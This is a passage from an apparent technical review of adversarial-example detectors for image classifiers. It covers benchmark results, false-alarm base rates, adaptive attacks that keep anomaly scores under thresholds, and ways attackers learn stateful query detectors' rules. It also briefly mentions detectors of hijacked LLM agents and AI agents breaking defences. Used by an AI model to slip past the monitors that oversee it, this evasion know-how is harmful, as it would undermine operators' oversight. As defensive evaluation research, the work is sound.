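An AUROC of 0.12% is far worse than chance and means that the energy score almost always rated attacked images as more normal than natural ones. PGD keeps pushing the output towards an error after the label has flipped, so the wrong class ends up with a very large logit, which the energy score counts as a sign of a normal image. Twelve of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 6% against this attack. A defender could reverse the energy score and catch nearly all PGD images, but the reversed score would do worse than chance against FGSM and DeepFool, and it would flag the clearest natural images first.

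DeepFool is also difficult to detect, in its case because it changes the input so little. On ResNet-50, no detector had an AUROC above 65.5% against it.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that only the two Mahalanobis detectors worked even partly on ResNet-50. The ordinary version was nearly perfect against PGD but no better than guessing against FGSM and DeepFool. The relative version was more consistent, with AUROCs between 74.7% and 81.0% for all four attacks on CIFAR-100. But against FGSM on ImageNet, the simple energy score did slightly better than either.

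The results look worse at a fixed threshold. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 84.5% against PGD, the highest of the 16 detectors. When its threshold was set to pass 95% of natural images, it missed 48% of PGD attacks, 54% of DeepFool attacks and 78% of masked attacks.

### Newer detectors

Papers on some recent detectors report much better figures. GeoDetect, by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, detects attacks on models that link images with text. It uses four scores: Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), and the average distance to the nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images.

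The attacks changed pixel values by up to eight grey levels in ten steps, and some also replaced a word or part of a word in the text. Half of the images were attacked and half were clean.

The results depended on the model's structure. CLIP is a widely used model that processes images and text separately. On one version of CLIP, all four scores had an AUROC of 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and between 96.6% and 99.7% on ImageNet. An existing detector that uses softmax scores had an AUROC between 41% and 96% on the same model.

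Two other models, ALBEF and TCL, have an extra part that combines the image with the text. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was again close to 100% when the attack targeted ALBEF's image features, but it fell to 81.4% when the attack targeted the combined features. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC fell to 51.9% on the combined-feature attacks, and it would have had to flag 93.6% of the natural images to catch 95% of them.

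The nearest-neighbour detector did even worse on TCL in a task that matches images with captions, with an AUROC of about 33% compared with about 84% for LID. LID probably did better because it also uses the layers that combine image and text, whereas the nearest-neighbour score uses only the image features. A detector can therefore miss an attack that mainly affects a part of the model it does not measure.

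*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Fujitsu detector that rounds each pixel value up or down to a prime number, using a secret key to set the direction. A small attack moves the image a long way in the classifier's feature space but usually has much less effect on the rounded version. The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours in both spaces and measures how much the two sets disagree. A classifier trained on attacks then labels the disagreement as suspicious or not.

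On CIFAR-10, this detector's accuracy was 97.0% to 97.8% across eight attacks. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged 1.1% to 2.4% of natural images. In another test, Kaul and colleagues trained it only on FGSM and PGD and tested it on four other attacks. It still caught at least 98% of the adversarial images, but the figures imply that it wrongly flagged 5% to 11% of natural ones.

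### Moving a detector to another network

A detector that uses a classifier's features may stop working when the owner replaces the classifier, because the new network represents the same picture with different numbers. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) look for a way to keep using the old detector.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector takes features from four stages of the classifier and converts each set into a list of 128 numbers. It compares the four lists, and a small network trained on clean and PGD-attacked images turns the lists and their similarities into a score. To move the detector to a new classifier, they freeze this network and train only an adapter. For each image, the adapter compares the new classifier's features with the old classifier's and corrects the new ones by a limited amount to suit the old detector.

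GraphRectify, which adapts an old detector to a new classifier, was tested on three classifier replacements, using three datasets of small images and different amounts of training data. Its average AUROC was 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. The old detector scored only 29.9% without an adapter, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

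GraphRectify helped most when the replacement was MobileNetV2, whose design differs from the original's, reaching 85.0% against 78.1% for training from scratch. With only 1% of the training data, however, training from scratch did better on average (78.9% against 76.4%). GraphRectify also has to run both the old and the new classifier on every input, which takes more computation.

These figures are not directly comparable with the others here. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained GraphRectify on ordinary attacks but tested it on attacks also designed to lower the detector's score, so the results probably understate how well it would do against an attacker unaware of the detector. The average AUROC also overstates how useful the detector is at a single threshold. At the fixed one they used, it classified only 70.8% of inputs correctly.

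### Confusing attacks with natural oddities

Tests that use only clean and attacked images don't measure how often a detector flags unusual natural inputs, such as fog, glare, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar object.

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, built a benchmark called BROAD. It uses ordinary ImageNet pictures as normal data, and its unusual inputs include objects from new classes, attacked images, and pictures with digitally added blur, noise, snow or extra brightness. The table shows how well four scores distinguished each kind of unusual input from the ordinary pictures on a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. All values are AUROCs.

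| Score | New classes | Attacks | Blur, noise, snow, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.6% | 58.5% | 78.6% |
| Energy | 95.5% | 59.7% | 83.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 97.4% | 74.8% | 83.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 89.2% | 85.6% | 95.6% |

BROAD tested 17 existing scores on two networks, and in 33 of the 34 cases the AUROC was higher for pictures degraded by blur or snow than for attacks. This was also true of the score that was best at finding attacks. A threshold low enough to catch most attacks would therefore probably flag most of the degraded pictures too.

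The benchmark may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the blur, noise, snow and brightness changes were at the highest of five intensities and many of the attacked images had not fooled the classifier. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also combined several scores, which made detection more even across kinds of input. But they aimed to flag anything unusual, and the combined score still separated degraded images from ordinary ones better than it separated attacked images from ordinary ones.

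It is also unclear when a natural input counts as unusual. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of CIFAR-10 pictures that become steadily brighter. The classifier labels 93.7% of the original pictures correctly, 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness, and 37.9% after a large one. If all the moderately brightened pictures count as out of distribution, a perfect detector would reject about four correct predictions for every wrong one.

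Guérin and colleagues therefore propose judging detectors by whether they catch the classifier's mistakes. By this standard, a detector is right to flag a foggy picture if the classifier misreads it. This is sensible for safety, but an operator who wants to know whether someone is attacking the system still needs a detector that can distinguish an adversarial sticker from fog.

Studies disagree on what counts as an attack. Kaul and colleagues treat Gaussian noise, a random change to each pixel, as a natural problem, and report that their detector's accuracy stayed at 96.4% on noisy pictures. But they classify Gaussian blur as an attack and count it as a success that the detector caught 73% of the blurred pictures, even though an out-of-focus lens can produce a similar blur.

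#### How often do studies test all three?

Few studies include attacked, naturally shifted and ordinary inputs in the same evaluation. Guille-Escuret and colleagues noted in 2023 that even tests covering both new classes and attacks were rare. Apart from BROAD, the examples include:

- ***Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021)** used CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, with new classes, FGSM attacks and several natural shifts. One test used Belgian signs as the unfamiliar objects, which is harder than using pictures of animals.
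- **Guérin and colleagues** built 27 test sets from new classes, changes such as blur and brightness, and three attacks.
- ***TASTE* (2026)** tested new kinds of pictures, digital corruptions, and attacks with several budgets.
- ***When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026)** also covered corruptions, attacks and out-of-distribution inputs. Its corruption tests included the official CIFAR-10-C set, with 19 types at five strengths each.

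A study that includes all three kinds of input still leaves a gap if it compares each kind only with ordinary pictures. A detector may be able to distinguish both foggy pictures and attacks from clear-weather pictures without being able to distinguish attacks from foggy pictures.

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for the two statistics in their batch test, USAD. The statistics distinguished batches of PGD images from batches of CIFAR-10.1, the newer set of unaltered pictures of the same classes, with AUROCs of 99.96% and 100%. But every picture in an attacked batch was an attack, and CIFAR-10.1 is a much milder change than heavy fog or a dirty lens. The result shows that some natural shifts are easy to distinguish from attacks, at least when the detector can examine 50 pictures together.

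### False alarms at 20 frames a second

A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable false-alarm rate. Suppose 1% of natural frames are foggy and score higher than every attack, while all other natural frames score lower than every attack. The AUROC is 99%, but any threshold that catches even one attack also flags all the foggy frames.

A camera running at 20 frames a second records 72,000 frames an hour. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector would raise 3,600 false alarms an hour, or one a second. At 1.1%, the lowest rate implied by the figures from Kaul and colleagues, it would still raise about 800 an hour.

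The next question is how many of the alarms are real. If a share π of frames is attacked, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then

share of real alarms = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one frame in a million is attacked, and the detector catches 95% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate. In a million frames, it raises about 0.95 true alarms on average and about 50,000 false ones, so only about 2 alarms in 100,000 are real. The table shows how low the false-alarm rate must be for a larger share of alarms to be real.

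| False-alarm rate per frame | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,600 an hour | 0.002% |
| 1% | 720 an hour | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 72 an hour | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 every 14 hours | 49% |
| 1.4 in 100 million | 1 every 1,000 hours | 99% |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would barely change these results, because nearly all the unwanted alarms come from natural frames. Most alarms will be real only if the false-alarm rate is lower than the share of attacked frames.

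Computer security researchers know this problem as the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson described for intrusion detection in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and only a few reached 1 in 1,000. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision (the share of alarms that are real) together with the detection rate, and calculating the AUROC only over false-alarm rates that a user could tolerate.

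*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates detectors for attacks that make a language model agent act against its user's wishes. One detector had an AUROC of 87.9%. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks.

The detector's false alarm rate also depended on the choice of harmless cases. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of a more difficult set. If all the harmless cases had been ordinary, 11.7% of its alarms would have been real, compared with only 3.9% if all had been difficult. Image detectors could have the same problem if their designers measure false alarms on clear pictures and then use the detectors in bad weather.

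#### Measuring a very low false-alarm rate

Showing that a false-alarm rate is low enough takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent natural inputs, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a detector that raises no false alarms on them could still have a rate of 3 in 10,000. On a camera running at 20 frames per second, that is about 22 false alarms an hour.

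To support a claim of one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the detector would have to run for about 3,000 hours without a false alarm. The recordings would also have to include the weather, roads and lighting in which it will be used.

*PASA* (2024), which presents a detector that needs no training on attacks, warns that a threshold set for a given false-alarm rate on one dataset is unlikely to produce the same rate on test data. Its experiments used thresholds set for rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which are far higher than a car could tolerate. A small absolute error in the rate matters much more when the target is 1.4 in 100 million.

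### Pooling alarms over successive frames

A system could wait to act until several frames in a row look suspicious. A sticker on a road sign, for example, stays in view for many frames.

If errors in different frames were independent, requiring six alarms in a row would work extremely well. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that six natural frames all trigger an alarm is 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 in 100 million, which works out to roughly one false alarm every 900 hours. Collecting six frames would take only 0.3 seconds, and a detector that catches 95% of attacked frames would almost certainly flag six in a row during the two seconds the sign was visible.

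But errors in neighbouring frames are correlated. Fog that triggers an alarm in one frame looks nearly the same in the next. Suppose the overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but after one false alarm the next frame has a 90% chance of another. The six-frame rule would then produce about 210 separate false alarms an hour instead of one every 900 hours.

Missed attacks are also correlated across frames. If the detector accepts a sticker in one frame, it may keep doing so until the distance or angle changes enough to affect the score. Forty frames of the same sticker are therefore much weaker evidence than 40 unrelated attacks.

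Pooling still helps with brief errors, such as sensor noise that changes from frame to frame, but it helps least with lasting natural conditions. A dirty lens may keep the anomaly score high for a whole journey, and requiring more high-scoring frames in a row would only delay the false alarm.

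## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector also has to keep the anomaly score below the threshold. But a detector that accepts nearly all natural inputs has to accept a wide range of scores, and the attacker needs only one input that the model mislabels and whose score falls within that range.

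In the two-class Mahalanobis example, the detector flagged the point (3, 1.5). The point (3.5, 0.5) scores (3.5 − 4)²/1 + 0.5²/0.25 = 1.25, so it passes, and the classifier still assigns it to the second class. If the features were Gaussian, more than half of the natural inputs in that class would score higher.

The attacker can change features only by changing pixels, so the perturbation budget might put some such points out of reach. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values to adjust, and a detector usually adds only one more number to control. Most anomaly scores are also smooth functions, so an attacker who can calculate which pixel changes push the label towards an error can usually calculate which ones lower the score.

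A detector may have a high AUROC against ordinary attacks only because those attacks share a side effect, such as the very large logits that projected gradient descent (PGD) produces. An attacker who knows about the detector can avoid that side effect and still make the model give a wrong label.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed how large this problem was. They examined ten detectors from seven recent papers and considered all three kinds of attacker, from unaware to informed. Three of the detectors used a network trained to recognise attacks, three used principal component analysis (PCA), two compared inputs statistically with natural data, and two checked whether the classifier's answer stayed the same after blurring the input or randomly changing the network.

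Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than reported, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Several of the original papers had relied on weak attacks such as FGSM and JSMA. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.

The added-class detector by Grosse and colleagues still caught 98.5% of these attacks on handwritten digits. But on CIFAR-10, for which its designers had made no claims, it caught 70% with a 40% false alarm rate. Another detector, which uses the outputs of the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a 28% false alarm rate. The maximum mean discrepancy test could detect most earlier attacks from only 50 altered inputs, but it failed to detect this one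 on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000.

Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 for a different reason. In 80% of cases, the altered picture was in a denser region of the feature space than the original, so the detector scored it as more normal.

One PCA detector worked on images of digits, but only because the dataset's creators had centred each digit in a larger frame, which left the pixels near the edge almost always black. Attacks made some of these pixels slightly grey, and the detector picked up the change. CIFAR-10 pictures have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked and natural pictures in that dataset.

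All ten detectors failed against the informed attacker. Carlini and Wagner measured how much each one helped by the L2 distance between the original image and the attacker's altered version. A working detector should force the attacker to make a much larger change, ideally one that a person would notice. The table shows the average change for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Data | Change needed without the detector | Change needed with it |
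|---|---|---|---|
| Added outlier class | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads the inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Repeated runs with random parts switched off | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The attack on the added-class detector succeeded every time, with a change only 10% larger than before. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, the change grew from about 7% to 8% of the brightness range. Getting past the kernel density detector required a change large enough for people to begin to notice, but only on digits. Blurring the image first gave no protection against an attacker who accounted for the blur.

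Carlini and Wagner considered only one of the ten detectors not completely broken. It runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Their first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. After they reformulated the attack's objective, it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed a change about five times as large as without the detector, but people still couldn't see it.

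### When designers test their own detectors

Researchers responded by attacking their own defences before publishing them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of papers doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined thirteen defences, including several detectors, from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues found a stronger one in every case.

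One of the thirteen was *The Odds are Odd*, a detector that Roth and colleagues published in 2019. It adds random noise to an input and measures how the logits change. Ordinary attacks tend to produce images that are either unusually close to a class boundary or unusually deep inside the wrong class, and noise changes the logits of both kinds differently than it changes those of natural images. Tramèr and colleagues created adversarial images whose confidence and stability under noise were typical of natural images. The detector's published detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 71.4%, but it caught none of these images while still flagging some natural ones.

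*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (2019) proposes a detector that checks how stable a prediction is under noise and how many steps an attack takes to change it. Its designers tested it with an attack that optimized four objectives at once, which is hard to do well, and their version of PGD omitted a standard step. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the altered images.

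A third method, *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (2020), resisted attacks better. It trains one detector per class on attacks designed to fool that detector. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, one version withstood the attack on 30% of CIFAR-10 pictures in the original tests, and another on 55%. The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues lowered these figures to 11% and 37%. More attack steps and more random starting points lowered them by only one more percentage point, so the remaining resistance was probably real. But even 37% was less than ordinary adversarial training achieves without a detector.

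Later detectors failed too. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) tested four that were then among the best. Its attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 0% without triggering any detections. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) list more than thirty published defences, not all of them detectors, that later studies showed to be ineffective.

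Tramèr and colleagues believed that people would always have to design such attacks by hand. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could design them when given a paper and its code. The best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations, and another broke 75% of 24 simplified versions written for teaching. These results are from March 2025, and current models would probably do better. Designing an attack against a particular detector may therefore no longer require a specialist.

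### How to test a detector

Carlini and Wagner's advice from 2017 is still a good minimum standard. Designers should use the strongest available attacks, show that an attack aimed at the detector fails, and test on more than handwritten digits. They should also report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, including the detection rate at 1% false alarms. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a detector with 60% accuracy could be a useful one that misses many attacks but never raises a false alarm, or a useless one that flags most natural images. Designers should also publish their code. Carlini and Wagner couldn't get the code for seven of the ten detectors and had to write their own versions.

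*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete. If the designer then changes the defence, it has to be tested again with a new attack. The paper compares this to keeping test data separate from training data. It also recommends trying several attacks on each image and counting the defence as having failed on that image if any of them works.

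Reusing an attack that defeated an earlier detector is not enough to test a new one. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They recommend keeping the attack as simple as possible, because a complicated attack that fails may have failed for reasons unrelated to the detector.

Few detectors have passed a test like this, and the results for those that do best are still modest.

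### The position in late 2026

In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared five detectors by attacking each one through its own score. Four were familiar types: maximum softmax probability, energy, a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and a logistic regression on the classifier's internal activations. The fifth was their own, a separately trained network they call a verifier.

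The detection thresholds allowed about 5% false alarms. The bypass rate in the table is how often the detector accepted an attack that had fooled the classifier. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger pictures of animals and vehicles. The attacks could change pixel values by up to eight grey levels, except in the last row.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
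| Maximum softmax probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, L2 attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The four familiar detectors offered almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, their AUROCs were between 0.6% and 3.0%, so they nearly always scored attacked images as more normal than natural ones. The verifier did much better, but more than half of the attacks still passed it.

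#### How the verifier works

The verifier is a second image classifier that checks the first one's answer. If the first classifier labels a picture "cat", the detector rejects the picture if the verifier gives "cat" too low a probability. Each class has its own threshold.

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, which stays fixed during training. The training procedure repeatedly alters pictures so that the classifier chooses a particular wrong label and the verifier becomes less confident in the right one. The verifier learns to give these pictures their original labels, and the procedure then creates new attacks against the updated verifier. The verifier also learns to imitate the classifier's probabilities on unaltered pictures, which helps it stay accurate.

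*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) already described training a detector this way, as a game in which the attacker adjusts the image to increase the detector's error while the defender adjusts the detector to reduce it.

The training lowers the verifier's accuracy on natural images. It correctly labels 85.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 93.4% for the original classifier. This doesn't directly lower the system's accuracy, because the original classifier still supplies the label. But the verifier disagrees with many correct labels, so the thresholds have to be lenient to keep false alarms near 5%, which probably lets more attacks through. The second network also roughly doubles the computation.

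Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed parts of the training to see which mattered. When they left out the attacks aimed at the verifier, the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8% in one training run, which made the verifier as weak as the other detectors. The full method also uses "activation signatures", patterns typical of natural images in each class, to make the training attacks look more normal inside the classifier. These signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on unaltered images but made detection slightly worse, raising the average bypass rate from 51.1% to 57.2%.

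The benefit therefore comes from training on adaptive attacks, and the verifier detects an altered picture largely by classifying it correctly. This makes the verifier similar to an ordinary classifier with adversarial training.

#### The weakness under a different distance

The verifier was trained on PGD, but it did equally well against two other attacks with the same limit of eight grey levels. It did far worse against attacks limited by L2 distance, which allows large changes to a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, 95.6% of these attacks got past it.

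The size of the budget may explain part of the difference. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by eight grey levels gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, whereas the L2 attack was allowed 3.0. The same eight-level change to an STL-10 picture at its usual size of 96 by 96 pixels gives about 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is comparatively strict there, which may be why only 37.6% of L2 attacks passed on STL-10. Whatever the explanation, a verifier trained for one kind of change isn't guaranteed to work against another, and a sticker or a patch of glare can change pixels by more than eight grey levels.

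These bypass rates may also be too low, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed both the verifier and the attacks on it. The same was true of most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues later retested: their designers had also designed the original attacks.

#### Conflicting results for distance-based detectors

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues write that their GeoDetect method, whose scores reached an AUROC of 100% on one version of CLIP, remains effective when the attacker knows about it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested the same four types of score on another version of CLIP, with attacks aimed at each one. The scores reached AUROCs of only 62% to 78%.

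The same paper presents a new detector that compares an image with many general text descriptions and looks for an unusual pattern of similarities. Its AUROC was between 91% and 99.9% when trained and tested on the same ordinary attack, but only 77% to 86% against attacks aimed at it. It took about 29 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 6 for the Mahalanobis score.

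These numbers depend heavily on the test. Under adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of about 69% in the CLIP experiments but below 1% in *Learning to Verify*. The two studies used different classifiers and different versions of the distance. The attacks in the CLIP study may also have been optimized less thoroughly to evade the detector, so the 69% is better read as an upper limit on the detector's performance than as an estimate of it.

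### Do real attackers know this much?

A common reply is that real attackers rarely have the classifier's parameters, let alone the detector's. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this argument for network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients and usually cannot send it test inputs. The paper cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients to avoid detection. The attacks on the phishing detector that NIST describes are consistent with this, since they used cropping and blurring, which don't require gradients.

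Attackers don't need gradients, though. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) discusses an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. Simpler methods are still easy, which may also explain the lack of recorded cases. If a detector stops the simple attacks, some attackers will have a reason to try more difficult ones.

Attackers can also develop their attacks on a substitute model. Carlini and Wagner tested this by giving the attacker half the training data and the defender the other half. Attacks on the attacker's copy of the added-class detector also fooled the defender's version 98% of the time. The average change was 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither side had a detector, so hiding the detector's parameters gave very little protection. Against kernel density on digits, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well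 as a fully informed one.

These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the network's design and had data from the same collection. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time and need a substitute network very similar to the target. Secrecy can therefore reduce the success rate, particularly if the attacker has to guess which network the defender uses. It offers less protection for a mass-produced product, because someone who wants to fool a certain model of car can buy one and test stickers on it in private.

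### Watching for a suspicious series of queries

An attacker without a good substitute for the real system can experiment on the system itself if it accepts queries, as online image-recognition services do. The attacker submits many slightly different versions of a picture and uses the answers to work out which changes help. This often takes thousands of queries, which the defender can also try to detect.

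*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for the series of similar queries an attacker sends, instead of judging each picture alone. A stateful detector stores a compact description of every recent query and compares each new one with them. If a query is too similar to earlier ones, the service can reject it or ban the account. Banning works poorly if attackers can open many accounts, so later systems such as Blacklight compare queries across all accounts. Blacklight initially stopped every query-based attack its designers tried.

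The detector needs a rule for when queries are too similar. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that this creates an unavoidable trade-off. A broader rule catches more attacks but also flags more harmless queries.

Attackers can also learn the detector's rule. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues observed that every rejection reveals something about which queries the detector treats as similar. Their adaptive attacks used this information to make queries just different enough to avoid rejection. The best of these attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against four stateful detectors, including Blacklight, whereas earlier attacks had almost always failed against the strongest detector. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial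 Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) reported another attack, which Blacklight never detected in tests on ImageNet.

#### Adding a test for drift

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) describes a more elaborate version of stateful detection. The detector first groups similar queries, using secret random choices that make the rule harder for an attacker to learn. It then checks whether the classifier's probabilities drift over time within a group. Stills from a fixed surveillance camera look alike, but their probabilities vary without a clear trend. In an attack, each query builds on the previous answers, so the probability of the original label tends to change steadily.

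The second check greatly reduced false alarms. In one experiment with 100 sequences of surveillance stills, Blacklight flagged all of them with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings, while the new method flagged none. When Lee, Fang and Chang mixed attack queries with thousands of harmless ones, the new method detected nearly all the attacks, after an average of about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Without a defence, two of the five kinds of attack in that test need roughly 20,000 to 35,000 queries to succeed.

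The average false-alarm rate in the mixed test was 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is hard to interpret because the paper defines the rate both as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. If 6% of harmless queries triggered an alarm, a busy service would have to investigate a large number of them.

Lee, Fang and Chang also tested the adaptive attack by Feng and colleagues on 20 pictures from each dataset, and it never succeeded within 50,000 queries. But the version they ran also never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, and succeeded only 35% to 55% of the time on ImageNet, far below the nearly 100% that Feng and colleagues reported for their best attacks. The attack was also designed for earlier detectors, and nobody had adapted it to hide the drift in probabilities. By Tramèr and colleagues'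 standard, this test is a useful first check but not strong evidence of security.

The drift test would also be hard to use on a car. As the car approaches a road sign, the sign grows in the image, and the classifier's probabilities may change steadily without any attack.

More importantly, a query detector can't help against a sticker in the street. The attacker can design the sticker on a substitute model or another car, without querying the car that will eventually pass it. That car's camera captures only the finished sticker, so its detector has no record of the failed attempts that would have exposed the attacker.

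## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it is to notice an altered picture than to work out what it originally showed. Researchers have usually assumed that noticing is easier. Anyone with a detector that withstands every attack within distance ε can turn it into a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2. This classifier makes no more errors than the detector and needs no extra training data, but it takes an impractical amount of computation.

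Suppose a research team claims that its detector either rejects or correctly labels 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures under any attack of up to eight grey levels. According to the theorem, this implies that a classifier can label 90% of the pictures correctly under any attack of up to four grey levels. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached about 79%, so other researchers would be sceptical if a team claimed 90% for a classifier. The detector claim sounds more believable because detectors have no such familiar record to beat.

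### Robust risk with and without a reject option

The theorem compares two error rates. Let x be a natural input with the correct label y, x̂ an altered version, and d the distance between them. The robust risk of a classifier f is

R_ε(f) = share of inputs x for which some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε gives f(x̂) ≠ y

A single successful attack within the budget is enough for the input to count as an error. Tramèr uses "detector" for a classifier together with its rejection rule. If g is a detector and ⊥ means "reject", its robust risk with detection is

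R_ε^det(g) = share of inputs x for which g(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε gives a g(x̂) that is neither y nor ⊥

The detector may reject any altered input without penalty, but rejecting a natural input is an error. Otherwise, a detector that rejected everything would have a perfect score. Robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust risk.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

The new classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

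1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the natural inputs lie on a line at 0 (class A) and 10 (class B), and an attacker can move an input by at most ε = 4. The detector answers A up to 1 and B from 9, and rejects everything in between. An attacker who starts at 0 can get no further than 4, and the detector either answers A or rejects the input all the way there. The same holds for B starting from 10, so the detector is robust.

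The classifier only has to withstand changes of up to 2. If the attacker moves the input from 0 to 1.8, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from −0.2 to 3.8, where the only accepted points are those up to 1. These are all labelled A, so it correctly answers A. At 5 it would find no accepted point and have to guess, but 5 is more than 2 away from both natural inputs.

The proof for the general case follows the same steps. It starts with a natural input x that the detector handles robustly at distance ε. The attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away.

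- **If the detector accepts x̂,** its label must be correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
- **If the detector rejects x̂,** the search will find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.
- **Whatever input x′ the search finds** has the correct label. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector labels every input it accepts within that distance correctly.

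The classifier is therefore correct wherever the detector is robust, so its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε. It also assigns the same label as the detector to every natural input that the detector accepts, so its accuracy on natural inputs is at least as high as the detector's.

The classifier is impractical because its search is too large. For a budget of eight grey levels, it has to cover changes of up to four levels in either direction, so each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture has up to nine possibilities. The number of candidate pictures has more than 2,900 digits. A gradient-based search would be faster, but it could miss the accepted inputs.

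#### Why the distance halves

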